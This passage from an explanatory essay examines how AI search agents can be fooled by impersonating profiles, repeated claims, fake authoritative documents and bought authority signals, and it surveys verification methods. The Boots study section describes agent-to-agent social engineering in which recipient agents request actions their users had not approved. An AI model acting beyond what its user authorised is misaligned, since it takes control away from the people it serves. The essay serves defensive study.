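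D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student if repeating a table changes the student's answer. The researchers then trained the student for another 200 steps on the first term alone.

The training examples covered 12 of the fictional entities and used only newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users. The researchers also told the trained model to consider credibility. Together, the training and the instruction had these effects:

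| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before | Effect of repetition, after | Preference for government without repetition, before | Preference for government without repetition, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no named source | 45.9 points | 9.55 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

The first row shows the paper's best result, a 79.2% reduction in repetition bias that kept about 72.5% of the original preference. The method also worked on types of source absent from the training examples, so the student's training carried over beyond familiar types such as newspapers.

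However, this result comes from one small model that had to pick an answer without reasoning first. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicate tables would have solved the problem in their setting. Ellison's fraudster can reword each copy, which makes deletion much harder, and the researchers didn't test the training on reworded text. A model that has learned to ignore repetition might also give too little weight to independent sources that agree.

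### Agents have favourite websites

Models absorb the reputations of real sources from their training data. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between descriptions that had the same meaning but carried the names of different real newspapers, journals or shops. Several models consistently favoured particular names, and the larger models generally had stronger preferences.

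Some of these preferences were reasonable. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. Their use of follower counts was harder to justify. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but accounts with more followers when it chose between stories. Some models also reacted differently when a source's age was given as "established in" a certain year rather than as a number of years.

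In a test using real news articles about 3,855 events, researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles. This noticeably changed which articles the models chose, even though the text stayed the same. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the effect and sometimes increased it.

More specific instructions worked better in another test, where models chose between Amazon sellers. When the researchers told GPT-4.1-Nano to focus on price, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. Similarly, an agent looking for Ellison might do better if told to look for a link from her publisher than if told to ignore follower counts.

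Impersonators can also exploit account names. Khan and colleagues found that many models gave similar trust to an outlet's name, web address and social media handle when they looked alike, but that the trust could disappear when the handle looked different. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check to other sources 80% of the time when given the full name, but only 53% when given the organisation's real handle on X, @apfactcheck.

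The researchers warn that an impersonator could exploit this with a deceptive handle, though they didn't test any. If Ellison posts her drawings as @inkandheron, a fraudster who registers @maraellisonart may have the more convincing handle.

*In Agents We Trust* gave the models a few options to compare. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead let agents search the real web and choose from what they found. It tested 12 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, on 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and academic papers.

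An agent might choose a site often because its offers really are better. The researchers therefore compared items from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated the search results so that every item appeared once in every position. A site might also look popular only because its rivals were weak. To correct for this, they gave each site a rating β, with 0 as the average, and converted it into a preference score:

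τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

Here ν reflects how often an agent selects both of two items or neither. If ν were 2, a rating of 0.5 would give a score of about 0.12, meaning we would expect the agent to select that site's items about 12 percentage points more often than an average site's.

All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others in every category, and they largely agreed on which. Among hotel booking sites, for example, ten preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia. Newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones, so there is no sign here that the problem disappears as models improve.

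Agents' site preferences could outweigh the quality of the offer. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected exactly one. When the worse item came from a site the agent preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when it had no clear preference about either site. These figures are medians across the models and categories.

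The site's name was at least partly responsible for these preferences, which weakened when the researchers hid names and addresses. In every category, every model selected an item more often when the researchers attributed it to a preferred site than when they attributed the same title and content to an avoided one.

Song and colleagues identified two ways such a habit can arise. If the better item in training examples usually comes from one site, a model may learn to favour the site instead of checking the item. When a page leaves out information, an agent may also fill the gap with assumptions about its source. Supplying the missing details reduced the preference, as did a prompt that countered the assumptions.

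Ellison's plain site could be at a disadvantage in both ways, because its address is unfamiliar and it probably has little information about her availability or rates. A duplicate on a well-known portfolio service would have a familiar address and could cover everything a client might ask about.

### Knowing that a source is weak and using it anyway

A fraudster can also invent an institution. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this with agents that search at length and write reports. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. These were presented as research papers, blog posts, news articles or social media posts from supposed institutions with high, medium or low authority. In a pilot, one model's suggestions included the "Global Wealth Dynamics Institute" for the high level and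 the "Daily Wealth Watch Blog" for the low one.

The researchers added these documents to the material available to two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion rather than just mentioning it.

| Documents | Misled reports, open-source agents | Misled reports, Gemini Deep Research |
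|---|---|---|
| High authority, research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority, research paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority, research paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High authority, blog post | 53.0% | 41% |
| High authority, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High authority, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

Looking like a research paper influenced the open-source agents more than the institution's standing did, while the reverse was true for Gemini Deep Research. Anyone can imitate either feature with a language model. Ellison's fraudster might similarly create a professional-looking press kit from an invented illustration agency.

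The open-source agents never reached the false conclusions without a misleading document, but with just one, they reached them in 54.7% of their reports on average. Five documents raised this only to 58.3%. Repetition had a large effect in *Whose Facts Win?*, but perhaps it mattered less here because a single detailed document was already persuasive. Search rank also had little effect. The agents reached the false conclusions in 66.2% of reports when the documents were at the front of the results and 64.5% when they were at the back. This weakens the suspicion that first place alone fooled the agents in the Synthetic Web experiment.

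The models could recognise these documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search had all checked it and judged it misleading. The open-source agents ran on three of those five models, yet they still adopted many of the false conclusions. They were writing a report, and apparently didn't check each document as carefully as a model whose only job was to check it.

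Telling the agent to verify evidence helped, as did adding a second agent to check the finished report. Across the three models, 60–76% of DeerFlow's reports were misled with neither defence, and 15–62% with both. For one model, Intern-S1-Pro, the two defences together worked slightly worse than either alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated material, so it may have found the false documents again and believed them.

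*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found a similar gap between judgement and behaviour in older models. The researchers generated documents about fictional subjects in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. Every model could correctly say which sources were better when asked separately. The researchers then gave the models tasks that required them to act on that knowledge.

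In the first task, the only document with an answer came from an untrustworthy source, and the models had instructions to ignore such sources and say "I don't know". OpenAI's o3 repeated the unreliable answer at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but still repeated the answer 71.3% of the time when the source was fan fiction.

The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. o3 answered incorrectly no more than 8% of the time in 11 of 12 pairings of sources, and 27.7% of the time in the other, which paired Wikipedia with an unattributed document.

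The last task was to write a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and the summaries often included bad information. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote early in its reasoning that fan fiction was "not a factual source", but later included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe this as a common error, in which the model gradually stops applying its own warning.

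These results suggest that an agent is most at risk when the only source that answers the question is a weak one. If Ellison's own site lists no email address but a duplicate does, an agent might note that the duplicate looks doubtful and still give the user the address listed there. Current models may be better at avoiding this, since the SMeL Test predates them.

### The Daejon Love case

Experiments with invented institutions can't show whether fake signals work outside a laboratory, but a U.S. criminal case offers some evidence. In August 2026, prosecutors charged Daejon Love, 35, and Taylor Jamie Chan, 18, with wire fraud and conspiracy. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon, in *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (2026), alleged that Love met women through dating apps and persuaded them to put money into fake investments. He allegedly often posed as a player for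 the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, while Chan posed as his financial adviser.

Prosecutors said that the two men had received about $1.3 million and that investigators had identified 26 victims. *FBI Alleges 35 Additional Victims in Fraud Case Against Fake 49ers Player* (Ruskin, 2026) reports that by September the FBI had identified 35 more women as alleged victims. CBS News' *Daejon Love, man accused of posing as 49ers player, indicted* reports that Love was later indicted on a federal charge of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. These are allegations, and both men are presumed innocent unless convicted.

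Love's online persona allegedly combined several signals of authority. *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026) describes an FBI affidavit stating that he filmed himself appearing to sign a National Football League (NFL) contract. The league and the team told investigators that they had never employed him. *How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor* (Cohen, 2026) reports that investigators also found he had made purchases from Useviral and Buzzoid, which sell followers, likes and views. One TikTok video about his supposed 49ers teammates had nearly 100,000 views.

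This persona sometimes misled search tools. In the affidavit, which Cohen quotes, FBI agent Tyler Esswein wrote that search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player". When investigators searched for Love's name in January 2026, some results depicted him as one. Esswein attributed this to Love's false claims on social media in general, so the case doesn't show whether the purchased followers contributed. The affidavit also didn't establish how often the error occurred.

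Better evidence was available through a Google search. Court documents include a screenshot of the results for "daejon love 49ers", in which a link to the team's official roster appears between links to Love's social media profiles. But a search snippet doesn't show who is missing from a roster, so an agent would have to open the page, look for Love and treat his absence as evidence. That inference is sound for a roster because a team lists all its current players, but not for most other pages. Ellison's absence from a festival's list of featured illustrators, for example, would mean very little.

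The search terms may also have contributed, since the query included "49ers" and Love's own posts repeatedly connected him with the team. Searching neutrally for the roster and then checking it for his name would have given his posts less influence.

Love allegedly used the mistaken answers as evidence that he played for the 49ers. In a video described in Defector's *Daejon Love Will Go Down As A Scammer For The Ages*, he showed two screenshots of a Google AI result that called him a wide receiver for the team. "That's Google, that's not me," he said. If the result came from his own posts, as the affidavit suggests, it only repeated his claim, but viewers, or an agent that read a transcript, could easily have mistaken it for independent confirmation.

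Jason Friedman, whose company measures how visible financial advisers are in AI search, told Cohen that these systems treat consistency as their main sign of legitimacy. He pointed out that LinkedIn doesn't check whether a user really plays for the NFL. Friedman sells a related service, and companies disclose too little about their systems to confirm his claim about consistency, but it fits the reported facts. Chan's supposed profession was also easy to check, and he didn't appear in either of the public US databases of brokers and investment advisers.

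The case differs from Ellison's because the accounts described Love and he controlled them. An agent could have correctly verified his identity and his ownership of every account and still repeated the false claim about his career.

### How authority signals fail

In Fellegi–Sunter terms, a signal's usefulness depends on m, the share of genuine profiles that have it, and u, the share of duplicates that have it. The figures below are invented.

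| Signal | m | u | Effect if present | Effect if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge that requires an identity check | 0.2 | 0.002 | × 100 | × 0.80 |
| Badge that anyone can buy | 0.2 | 0.5 | × 0.4 | × 1.6 |
| Place on a major prize's own list of winners | 0.01 | 0.0001 | × 100 | × 0.99 |

The simplest failure is forgery. Ellison's fraudster can put a prize's logo on a duplicate or claim that a famous agency represents her. This works only if the agent accepts the logo or claim on the candidate's page. If the agent checks the prize's own list instead, the fraudster would have to alter a page that somebody else controls.

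A signal can also be real but bought, and then checking with its issuer doesn't help. Twitter, now X, originally gave check marks to accounts it had authenticated. In November 2022 it began selling them as part of a monthly subscription, and impersonators bought them almost at once. One account with a paid check mark posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. The real company had to apologise for the confusion.

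In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because it found X's verification check mark deceptive. The Commission said anyone could pay for one without X meaningfully verifying who was behind the account. The law doesn't require platforms to verify their users, but it prohibits them from falsely claiming to have done so.

The decision was about misleading people, and the experiments on agents didn't test check marks. But a model may have learned what the badge meant from text written before 2022. If fraudsters buy the badge more often than illustrators do, a model that applies the old meaning will treat it as strong evidence that a profile is real, when it is evidence that the profile is fake. The second row of the table shows this case.

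A page can seem trustworthy because a respected site hosts it. Song and colleagues treated every page under the same registered web address as coming from one source, and their agents may have generalised in a similar way. That is reasonable for a shop that controls its own listings, but less so for a site where users write their own pages, because the claims come from the user rather than the host. Ellison's fraudster could publish a fake interview with her in the contributors' section of a well-known magazine's website, and an agent that recognised only the magazine's name might treat it as reporting.

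Even an honest and competent authority can be wrong or out of date. Ellison's publisher knows that she illustrated the book, but it may still list an email address she gave up years ago. If it links to an old web address that she has let lapse and the fraudster has registered, the link will lead to a duplicate. An old date on the publisher's page would be a useful warning, but many pages don't have a date.

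Authority also depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. An agent that always ranked newspapers above individuals would wrongly rank *Pravda* higher. Similarly, Ellison is a better source than any newspaper about which email address she reads, provided the agent has really found her.

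Finally, a real person may have none of these signals. The table suggests that this should count for very little. For example, few illustrators win a major prize, so being absent from the list of winners barely changes the odds. Agents may give missing signals more weight than that. When agents in Song and colleagues' tests chose between a better and a worse item, their choice was affected more if an item came from a site they avoided than if it came from one they preferred. An agent with similar habits could reject Ellison's site because it looks obscure.

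This burden may fall unequally. Schuster and colleagues warn that institutions often reproduce the inequalities of their society. People from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than an institution that drowns them out. A real illustrator who self-publishes or works in a language with little press coverage may have fewer institutions to vouch for her.

### Why agents still need authority signals

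An agent that ignored all authority signals would probably do worse, because most are quick to check and often right. A civil registry is more likely than a random social media user to have someone's correct date of birth, and most large publishers describe their own illustrators correctly. Checking every claim from scratch would take far longer, and for someone as little known as Ellison there may be nothing else to check against.

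The experiments also suggest that distinguishing between sources protects agents. Gemini Deep Research adopted false conclusions in 54% of reports when the documents came from high-authority institutions, but in only 8% when they came from low-authority ones. In the SMeL Test, o3 repeated almost every unreliable answer when it had no alternative, but usually chose correctly when it could compare the source with a better one.

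Authority signals matter most when a fraudster relies on volume, because an agent without them has little to go on except how many pages agree. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition influenced models less when one side had a named source than when neither did, but even then models favored the repeated claim.

How hard a signal is to obtain is a better guide to its value than how impressive it looks. Followers can be bought, so a modest line on the publisher's website, which is not for sale, is better evidence than a following of 50,000.

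## Can a profile prove who controls it?

A profile's description of Mara Ellison can't prove who runs it, because a fraudster can copy the description. But Ellison can do things a fraudster can't, such as change her own website, sign a message with her secret key, or ask her publisher to link to her. Software can use several standards to check for acts like these. It can confirm, for example, that one party controls both a website and an account, but the agent still needs a reason to believe that this party is Ellison.

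### Tracing identity from an anchor

That reason has to come from an anchor, such as an official register, an employer's staff page or, in Ellison's case, her publisher's page about her. The agent opens the publisher's page, follows its link to a website and checks whether the website links back. It can then follow the website's links to Ellison's social media accounts and check whether each one links back.

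The agent should find the publisher by looking up the book that the user named. If it follows a link from a candidate profile instead, it may reach a fake publisher's website that the fraudster built to make the duplicates look genuine.

The publisher's link shows which site the publisher believes is Ellison's. A link back shows that whoever runs the site accepts the connection. If there is no link back, the publisher may have linked to the wrong site by mistake, such as the muralist's. A link back doesn't rule out fraud, though, because a fraudster would add one too. Links in both directions also matter between her site and her social media accounts. Anyone can open an account and link it to Ellison's site, so that link doesn't prove the account is hers unless her site links back to it.

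Every link in the chain could be wrong, so shorter chains are more reliable. As an invented example, if each link is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of three links is right about 86% of the time (0.95³).

An employer's page can work the same way. rOpenSci, an organisation that supports open research software, names Noam Ross as its executive director on its "about" page, and the page's code links to his profile on the social network Mastodon. rOpenSci's *A Primer on Domain Verification* (2025) explains that Mastodon checks only the link, not the sentence about his job. An agent can read both, so it can learn from one page which account is his and what he does.

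An anchor is useful only if the people who run it know the person and have no reason to invent them. *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (Waugh, 2025) describes Barbara Santini, one of Britain's most widely quoted psychologists, who did not exist. She appeared online mainly in profiles connected with a sex-toy website and sellers of CBD, a cannabis extract. A publicist working for those businesses had persuaded publishers to quote her. An agent that accepted one of the businesses as her employer would have traced an invented person to a real company.

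Dan Simon runs Qwoted, which connects journalists with sources. He told Waugh in 2026 that the fakes he encountered included "real agencies with fake experts". Qwoted had banned hundreds of agencies, executives and experts, although some were real people who had used AI to write their comments or had spoken outside their field.

### Fakes can verify each other

An agent that counted reciprocal links would choose a duplicate over Ellison if the fraudster's eleven duplicates all linked to one another. The duplicates would have 55 reciprocal links among them (11 × 10 / 2), while Ellison's site and her one social media account have one.

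The 55 links correctly suggest that one party runs all eleven pages, but they don't show who that party is. Almost any fraudster can create such links, so in Fellegi–Sunter terms u is close to 1, and finding one doesn't raise the odds that a profile is genuine. By contrast, a link from the publisher's page multiplied those odds by 120 in the earlier invented example.

The chain therefore has to start outside the candidates' control, just as TrustRank and SybilRank start from pages or accounts that people have checked.

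### Linking an account to a website

A website's owner can add the label rel="me" to a link's code to indicate that the linked page belongs to the same person. If Ellison lists her website on her Mastodon profile, Mastodon's software opens the site and looks for a rel="me" link to exactly that profile. If it finds one, it puts a check mark next to the website's address. The check mark covers only that address, not the name or biography on the profile.

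Mastodon's documentation, updated in April 2026, lists several conditions that make the check harder to trick. The website must use an encrypted connection, so an attacker can't alter the page on its way to Mastodon. Mastodon rejects addresses that contain look-alike letters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". It also ignores links inside a frame that displays another site's page.

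Mastodon calls a link to a "known and trusted" homepage the next best thing to checking identity documents. But the agent has no reason to trust Ellison's homepage until the publisher's link identifies it as hers. A duplicate with its own website and Mastodon account would get the same check mark.

The check runs when a user saves their profile, so the check mark might remain after the website has changed owners. An agent can avoid relying on an old result by opening both pages and looking for the links itself.

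Mastodon also lets a website credit an article's author by naming the author's account in the article's code. The credit appears only if the account's owner has listed that website as allowed to credit them. If Ellison's publisher used this feature on an article she wrote, it would connect her account directly to an anchor.

The social network Bluesky lets people use a web domain as their account name, or handle. Each account also has a permanent identifier, which Ellison would put in her domain's entry in the internet's address directory or in a file on her website. Software reads the identifier there, looks up the account's record and confirms that it names her domain.

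The atproto specification *Handle* requires software to check both directions, because otherwise anyone could create a handle for somebody else's account. For instance, the fraudster could point a newly bought domain at Ellison's real account, and people who recognised the account might then trust the domain.

*verification on bluesky is already perfect* (2024) argues that a domain handle shows one thing well: that the account and the website belong to the same person. It also argues that adding a badge that suggests prestige would only cause confusion. Bluesky added one anyway in April 2025. In its announcement, quoted in *Bluesky Adds Verification Badges*, Bluesky said that more than 270,000 accounts had linked their names to websites but that users wanted a clearer visual signal.

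Bluesky now gives blue checks to accounts it considers "authentic and notable", and selected organisations (Trusted Verifiers) can verify accounts too. Unlike the paid badges on X, these checks depend on somebody's judgement about the account. The 2024 essay is right about what a domain handle proves, but this doesn't much help someone who doesn't know which domain is Ellison's. Her publisher would provide that information by verifying her account. Bluesky itself might not consider a little-known illustrator notable enough for a check.

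### How a signature check works

A digital signature can prove that somebody holds a particular private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the holder's signatures, but not to produce them. People can connect keys to decentralised identifiers (DIDs), such as Bluesky's permanent account identifiers, without relying on a single central authority. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published version 1.0 of the DID standard as a formal recommendation in 2022.

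Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe how software could use DIDs to check the identity of AI agents. Applied to Ellison, with her publisher as the anchor, a check could work like this:

1. Ellison's software creates a private key and a public key, calculates her DID from the public key and records both in a public registry.
2. Her publisher adds the DID to its page about her.
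3. The agent reads the DID on the publisher's page and looks up the public key.
4. The agent sends the candidate site a new random number.
5. Ellison's software signs the number with her private key and returns the signature.
6. The agent uses her public key to check the signature.

The number has to be new each time, or the fraudster could record an old signature and send it again.

An example with small, invented numbers shows the arithmetic behind RSA, a common kind of signature. Ellison's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and her private key is 7. The agent sends the number 4. Her software calculates 4⁷, divides it by 33 and returns the remainder, 16. The agent then calculates 16³ and divides it by 33. The remainder is 4, the number the agent sent, so the signature is valid. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, so working out the private key from the public one isn't feasible.

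The fraudster can create a valid pair of keys too. Suppose the public key is 85 and 3, and the private key is 43. When asked to sign the number 4, the fraudster calculates 4⁴³, divides it by 85 and returns the remainder, 64.

| Public key the agent uses | Calculation | Remainder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster's | 64³ divided by 85 | 4 | Valid |
| Ellison's | 64³ divided by 33 | 25 | Invalid |

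If the fraudster presents Ellison's DID, the agent looks up her key and the signature fails. If the fraudster claims to be Ellison but presents a different DID, the signature passes, but the DID isn't hers.

Ramil and colleagues prove that neither approach works in their system, as long as nobody can forge a signature without the private key and each identifier belongs to only one party. In their example, a trading bot called AgentY uses its own valid identifier but tells a trading partner it is another bot, AgentX. The partner looks up the identifier in the registry, finds that it belongs to AgentY and rejects the claim.

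The trading partner can do this because the registry records which bot owns each identifier. It wouldn't record which Mara Ellison illustrated the picture book. If an agent copied a DID from a duplicate profile, the signature check would succeed, but the agent would learn only that the fraudster holds the matching key. The publisher's page, in step 2, connects a key to the illustrator.

### Credentials from somebody who knows her

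The publisher could also make that connection with a verifiable credential, a signed digital statement about the person who holds it. Ellison's credential might state that the owner of her DID illustrated the book. The agent would check the publisher's signature on the credential and then ask the owner of the DID to sign a new random number. The fraudster could copy the credential to a duplicate but couldn't sign the number with Ellison's key.

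A fraudster could still invent an illustrators' guild and issue a valid credential to every duplicate. The agent therefore needs independent evidence that the issuer is genuine, and must get the issuer's public key from a source the candidate doesn't control. Even an honest issuer can only confirm what it knows. The publisher can confirm that Ellison illustrated its book, but not that she won a prize from somebody else.

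The W3C published version 2.0 of its verifiable credentials standard in May 2025. Ramil and colleagues cite Microsoft Entra Verified ID and the European Blockchain Services Infrastructure as existing systems that use decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials. These systems serve companies and public authorities, so an agent would probably not find a credential from either on an illustrator's portfolio.

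Personhood credentials would show that their holder is one real person without naming them. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out the idea in 2024. An issuer, perhaps a government office, would check that an applicant was a real person who didn't already have its credential. The holder could use the credential on many websites, under a different pseudonym on each. A website could detect a second account made with the same credential, but two websites couldn't link their accounts to the same person.

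The fraudster is a real person and could get a credential too. A portfolio service that allowed one account per credential would limit the fraudster to one duplicate there, but the fraudster could still put eleven duplicates on eleven services, each with a valid credential. The separate pseudonyms that protect honest users' privacy would prevent an agent from discovering that one person ran them all. People could also lend or sell their credentials. Early credential systems exist, including World ID, which relies on iris scans, but portfolio sites seldom ask for a credential.

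### Signed drawings and signed pages

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for attaching signed records to images, videos and other files. A record can describe how someone made and edited a file. It also includes a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. If somebody changes the file, its hash no longer matches the record.

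Suppose Ellison signs all her drawings. The fraudster can copy the files together with their records, and her signatures will still be valid on the duplicate page because the files haven't changed. The records show who signed the files, not who runs the page that displays them. The fraudster could also remove the records and sign the drawings with another key. If Ellison had signed them first, a trustworthy date on her original signature might then show that.

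In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose extending C2PA records to web pages written for AI agents. Each record would identify the page's publisher, state how much human oversight the text had received and list its sources. They acknowledge that publishers could sign false statements. But a signature would make a lie traceable, and other parties could revoke the publisher's key, which would remove trust from everything the publisher had signed.

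The proposal places the full system in the last of three stages of adoption, after work by standards bodies. C2PA is an established standard for media files, but this use of it is still only proposed.

### What each method proves

The following table separates four questions that people can easily confuse when they see a "verified" label. "Uniqueness" means that one person can't get several of the same credential.

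| Method | Control of an account or key | Legal identity | Uniqueness | Truth of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rel="me" links | Yes, of the account and the website | No | No | No |
| Account name tied to a domain | Yes, of the account and the domain | No | No | No |
| C2PA record | Only of the key that signed the file | Only if someone checked the signer's identity | No | No |
| Signature linked to a DID | Yes, of the key | No | No | No |
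| Verifiable credential | Yes, if the holder also signs a new number | Only if the issuer checked it | Only if the issuer limits each person to one | Only the claims the issuer made, if the issuer was right |
| Personhood credential | Yes, of the credential | No, by design | Yes, for a single issuer | No |

A client hiring Ellison may not need her legal name as long as she controls the contact account, but someone transferring a large sum to her might need both her legal name and proof that she controls the account. None of the methods would have exposed the false 49ers player, who controlled his own accounts but allegedly lied about his career.

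### Stolen keys, lapsed domains and people without credentials

Anyone who steals Ellison's private key can sign as her and pass the agent's check, and she can't revoke the key until she discovers the theft. Ramil and colleagues reduce the danger by delaying large transactions. In their example, a trade worth more than $10,000 has to wait about 13 minutes, while a withdrawal of permission becomes final in about four, so an owner who notices a problem early enough can stop the trade. A user could similarly wait before sending money to a new account, although an illustrator would rarely notice a stolen key within a few minutes.

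Domains can also change owners. atproto requires evidence of control over a domain "at a point in time" and recommends that services save the results and recheck them periodically. If Ellison let her domain lapse, the fraudster could register it and connect it to a new Bluesky account, and the links would match in both directions. The new account would have a different permanent identifier, so an agent that had saved Ellison's old one could detect the change, but an agent looking for her for the first time would have nothing to compare it with.

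Official registers can give an agent a reliable starting point for identifying doctors and lawyers, but many professions, including illustration, have no register. A register may also list a person's workplace instead of their website, in which case the agent has to go on to the employer's page.

Few people use even the simpler methods. Bluesky reported 270,000 domain handles in April 2025, which belonged to less than 1% of its accounts. Most real illustrators therefore don't have one, so a missing domain handle is very weak evidence that a profile is fake.

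Verification can also exclude people or expose private information. Mastodon's system requires a web page that the user can edit, which someone who works only through a social media account may not have, although Mastodon presents the system as open to everyone. Mastodon also points out that users don't have to submit documents that might later leak. Checking identity documents avoids the need for a web page, but it could reveal the legal name of an illustrator who uses a pen name for safety.

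Bandara and colleagues expect that large publishers could afford their proposed system, but that an independent journalist with a blog might not. They suggest building the features into publishing platforms so that individual writers don't have to set them up.

### What happened with email

Email shows what may happen if verification becomes common. For a long time, scammers could easily put another organisation's address in the "From" line of a message. Three standards now make this harder. SPF lets the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its email. DKIM adds a digital signature to messages. DMARC checks whether the domain that passed either test matches the one in the "From" line, and lets the owner of the "From" domain tell receiving servers what to do with messages that fail this check.

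According to Bandara and colleagues, these standards significantly reduced some kinds of abuse but didn't eliminate spam or phishing, because attackers switched to other methods. For example, a scammer can register a domain that looks like a publisher's and set up all three standards correctly. The scammer's messages then pass every check because they do come from that domain. atproto warns of the same danger with account names, such as one that replaces the last letter of "PayPal" with the numeral 1.

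If agents required a link from a publisher, the fraudster impersonating Ellison might similarly try to take over her account, register a lapsed domain or persuade an employee to change the publisher's page. All of these take more effort than copying a biography and would be hard to repeat for thousands of illustrators. Verification could therefore prevent many impersonations, even if a determined attacker could get around it.

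### A verified sender can still mislead an agent

Confirming who sent a message doesn't show that the agent should act on it. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested this with AI agents that prepared short briefings for fictional users. Another agent, whose identity the system had confirmed, tried to get the recipient to request an action its user had not approved, such as publishing the briefing. The recipient could see what its user had approved.

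In the main comparison, the recipients made unauthorised requests in 38 of 80 attack cases. This rose to 61 when the system also showed them where the information in the reports had come from. It fell to 12 when the system instead gave them the results of trusted evidence checks and told them to check both the evidence and their permissions. With that help, they still completed all 80 legitimate tasks in a matching test.

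The recipients' facts were well supported in all these cases. The only violations were requests for actions the user hadn't approved, and separate software blocked all of them. The experiment used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and doesn't show why information about the reports' origins made the results worse. It also included no senders with false identities, so it can't show how much confirming identities helps.

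In another test, Boots had the sender remind the recipient of an earlier, more limited agreement. Unauthorised requests rose from 26 of 60 cases to 58 of 60, even though the agreement and the user's permissions were the same in both conditions. Similarly, an agent that had correctly identified Ellison's account might be told that, because it had agreed to discuss a book cover, it should now pay a deposit. If the user had authorised it only to ask about her rates, it should refuse, even if Ellison sent the message herself.

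### Checks outside the web

Some organisations now check people's identities in conversation as well as online. Demand for AI experts has brought deepfakes and chatbots posing as specialists to expert networks, which introduce investors to specialists. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, reported in October that the networks were adding more screening and identity checks, with questions designed to trip up AI avatars.

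Editors face a similar problem with people who pose as real journalists. In *The age of impersonators and AI*, Looi (2026) described hearing at a conference that the journal *Science* had begun to require a video call with every journalist after publishing an impersonator's work. Other editors there suggested asking callers to touch their faces and show the back of their monitors, which might reveal an AI video filter. Looi's own team planned to contact journalists through a second channel besides email. In an informal poll with only nine votes, direct messages were slightly more popular than video calls.

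These checks may catch an AI avatar, but a human impostor can also touch their face and answer questions. A video call would help identify Ellison only if the caller already knew what she looked like or asked about something only she would know. A second channel is similarly weak if its contact details come from the suspect profile, because the fraudster could control both channels.

The most useful call would probably be to Ellison's publisher, at a number listed on the publisher's own website. Its staff could confirm her email address or, if they didn't want to disclose it, forward the user's message to her.

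## How should an agent decide, and when should it decline to choose?

An agent looking for Mara Ellison may find twelve pages that match her biography and be unable to tell which is the original by reading them. The procedure below combines several checks into one decision. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, but researchers have tested some of its steps on other tasks.

1. Ask the user for facts that distinguish the person.
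2. Search in several different ways.
3. Group candidates that probably have the same maker.
4. Look for an anchor and follow its links.
5. Allow for the possibility that none of the candidates is right.
6. Compare the probability of being right with the cost of being wrong.
7. Answer, ask or abstain, and show the user the evidence.

### Ask the user before guessing

The user often knows more than they put in the request. They may have met Ellison at a festival or have an old email from her. The best facts are those a fraudster can't see or change. For example, if the user owns the picture book, its jacket may give Ellison's web address, which nobody can edit in a printed copy.

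The tool *mimeo* asks the user or stops when a name is ambiguous. None of the studies in its paper measures how often this check works, but other experiments suggest that asking is worthwhile.

In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave search agents multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, in which some steps had several plausible answers. A language model played the user and supplied a clue if the agent asked a suitable question. Agents that searched and then asked got past 93.4% of the 146 ambiguous steps on average, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed directly and 51.9% for those that searched heavily before guessing.

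The agents chose when to ask, so they may have asked at easier steps, though the gap appeared in all nine models compared. The researchers also ensured that one clue could resolve each ambiguity, but a real user may have no such clue. The result for heavy searching is still informative because, according to Tao and colleagues, an agent that keeps searching has often already noticed several candidates but doesn't ask the user about them.

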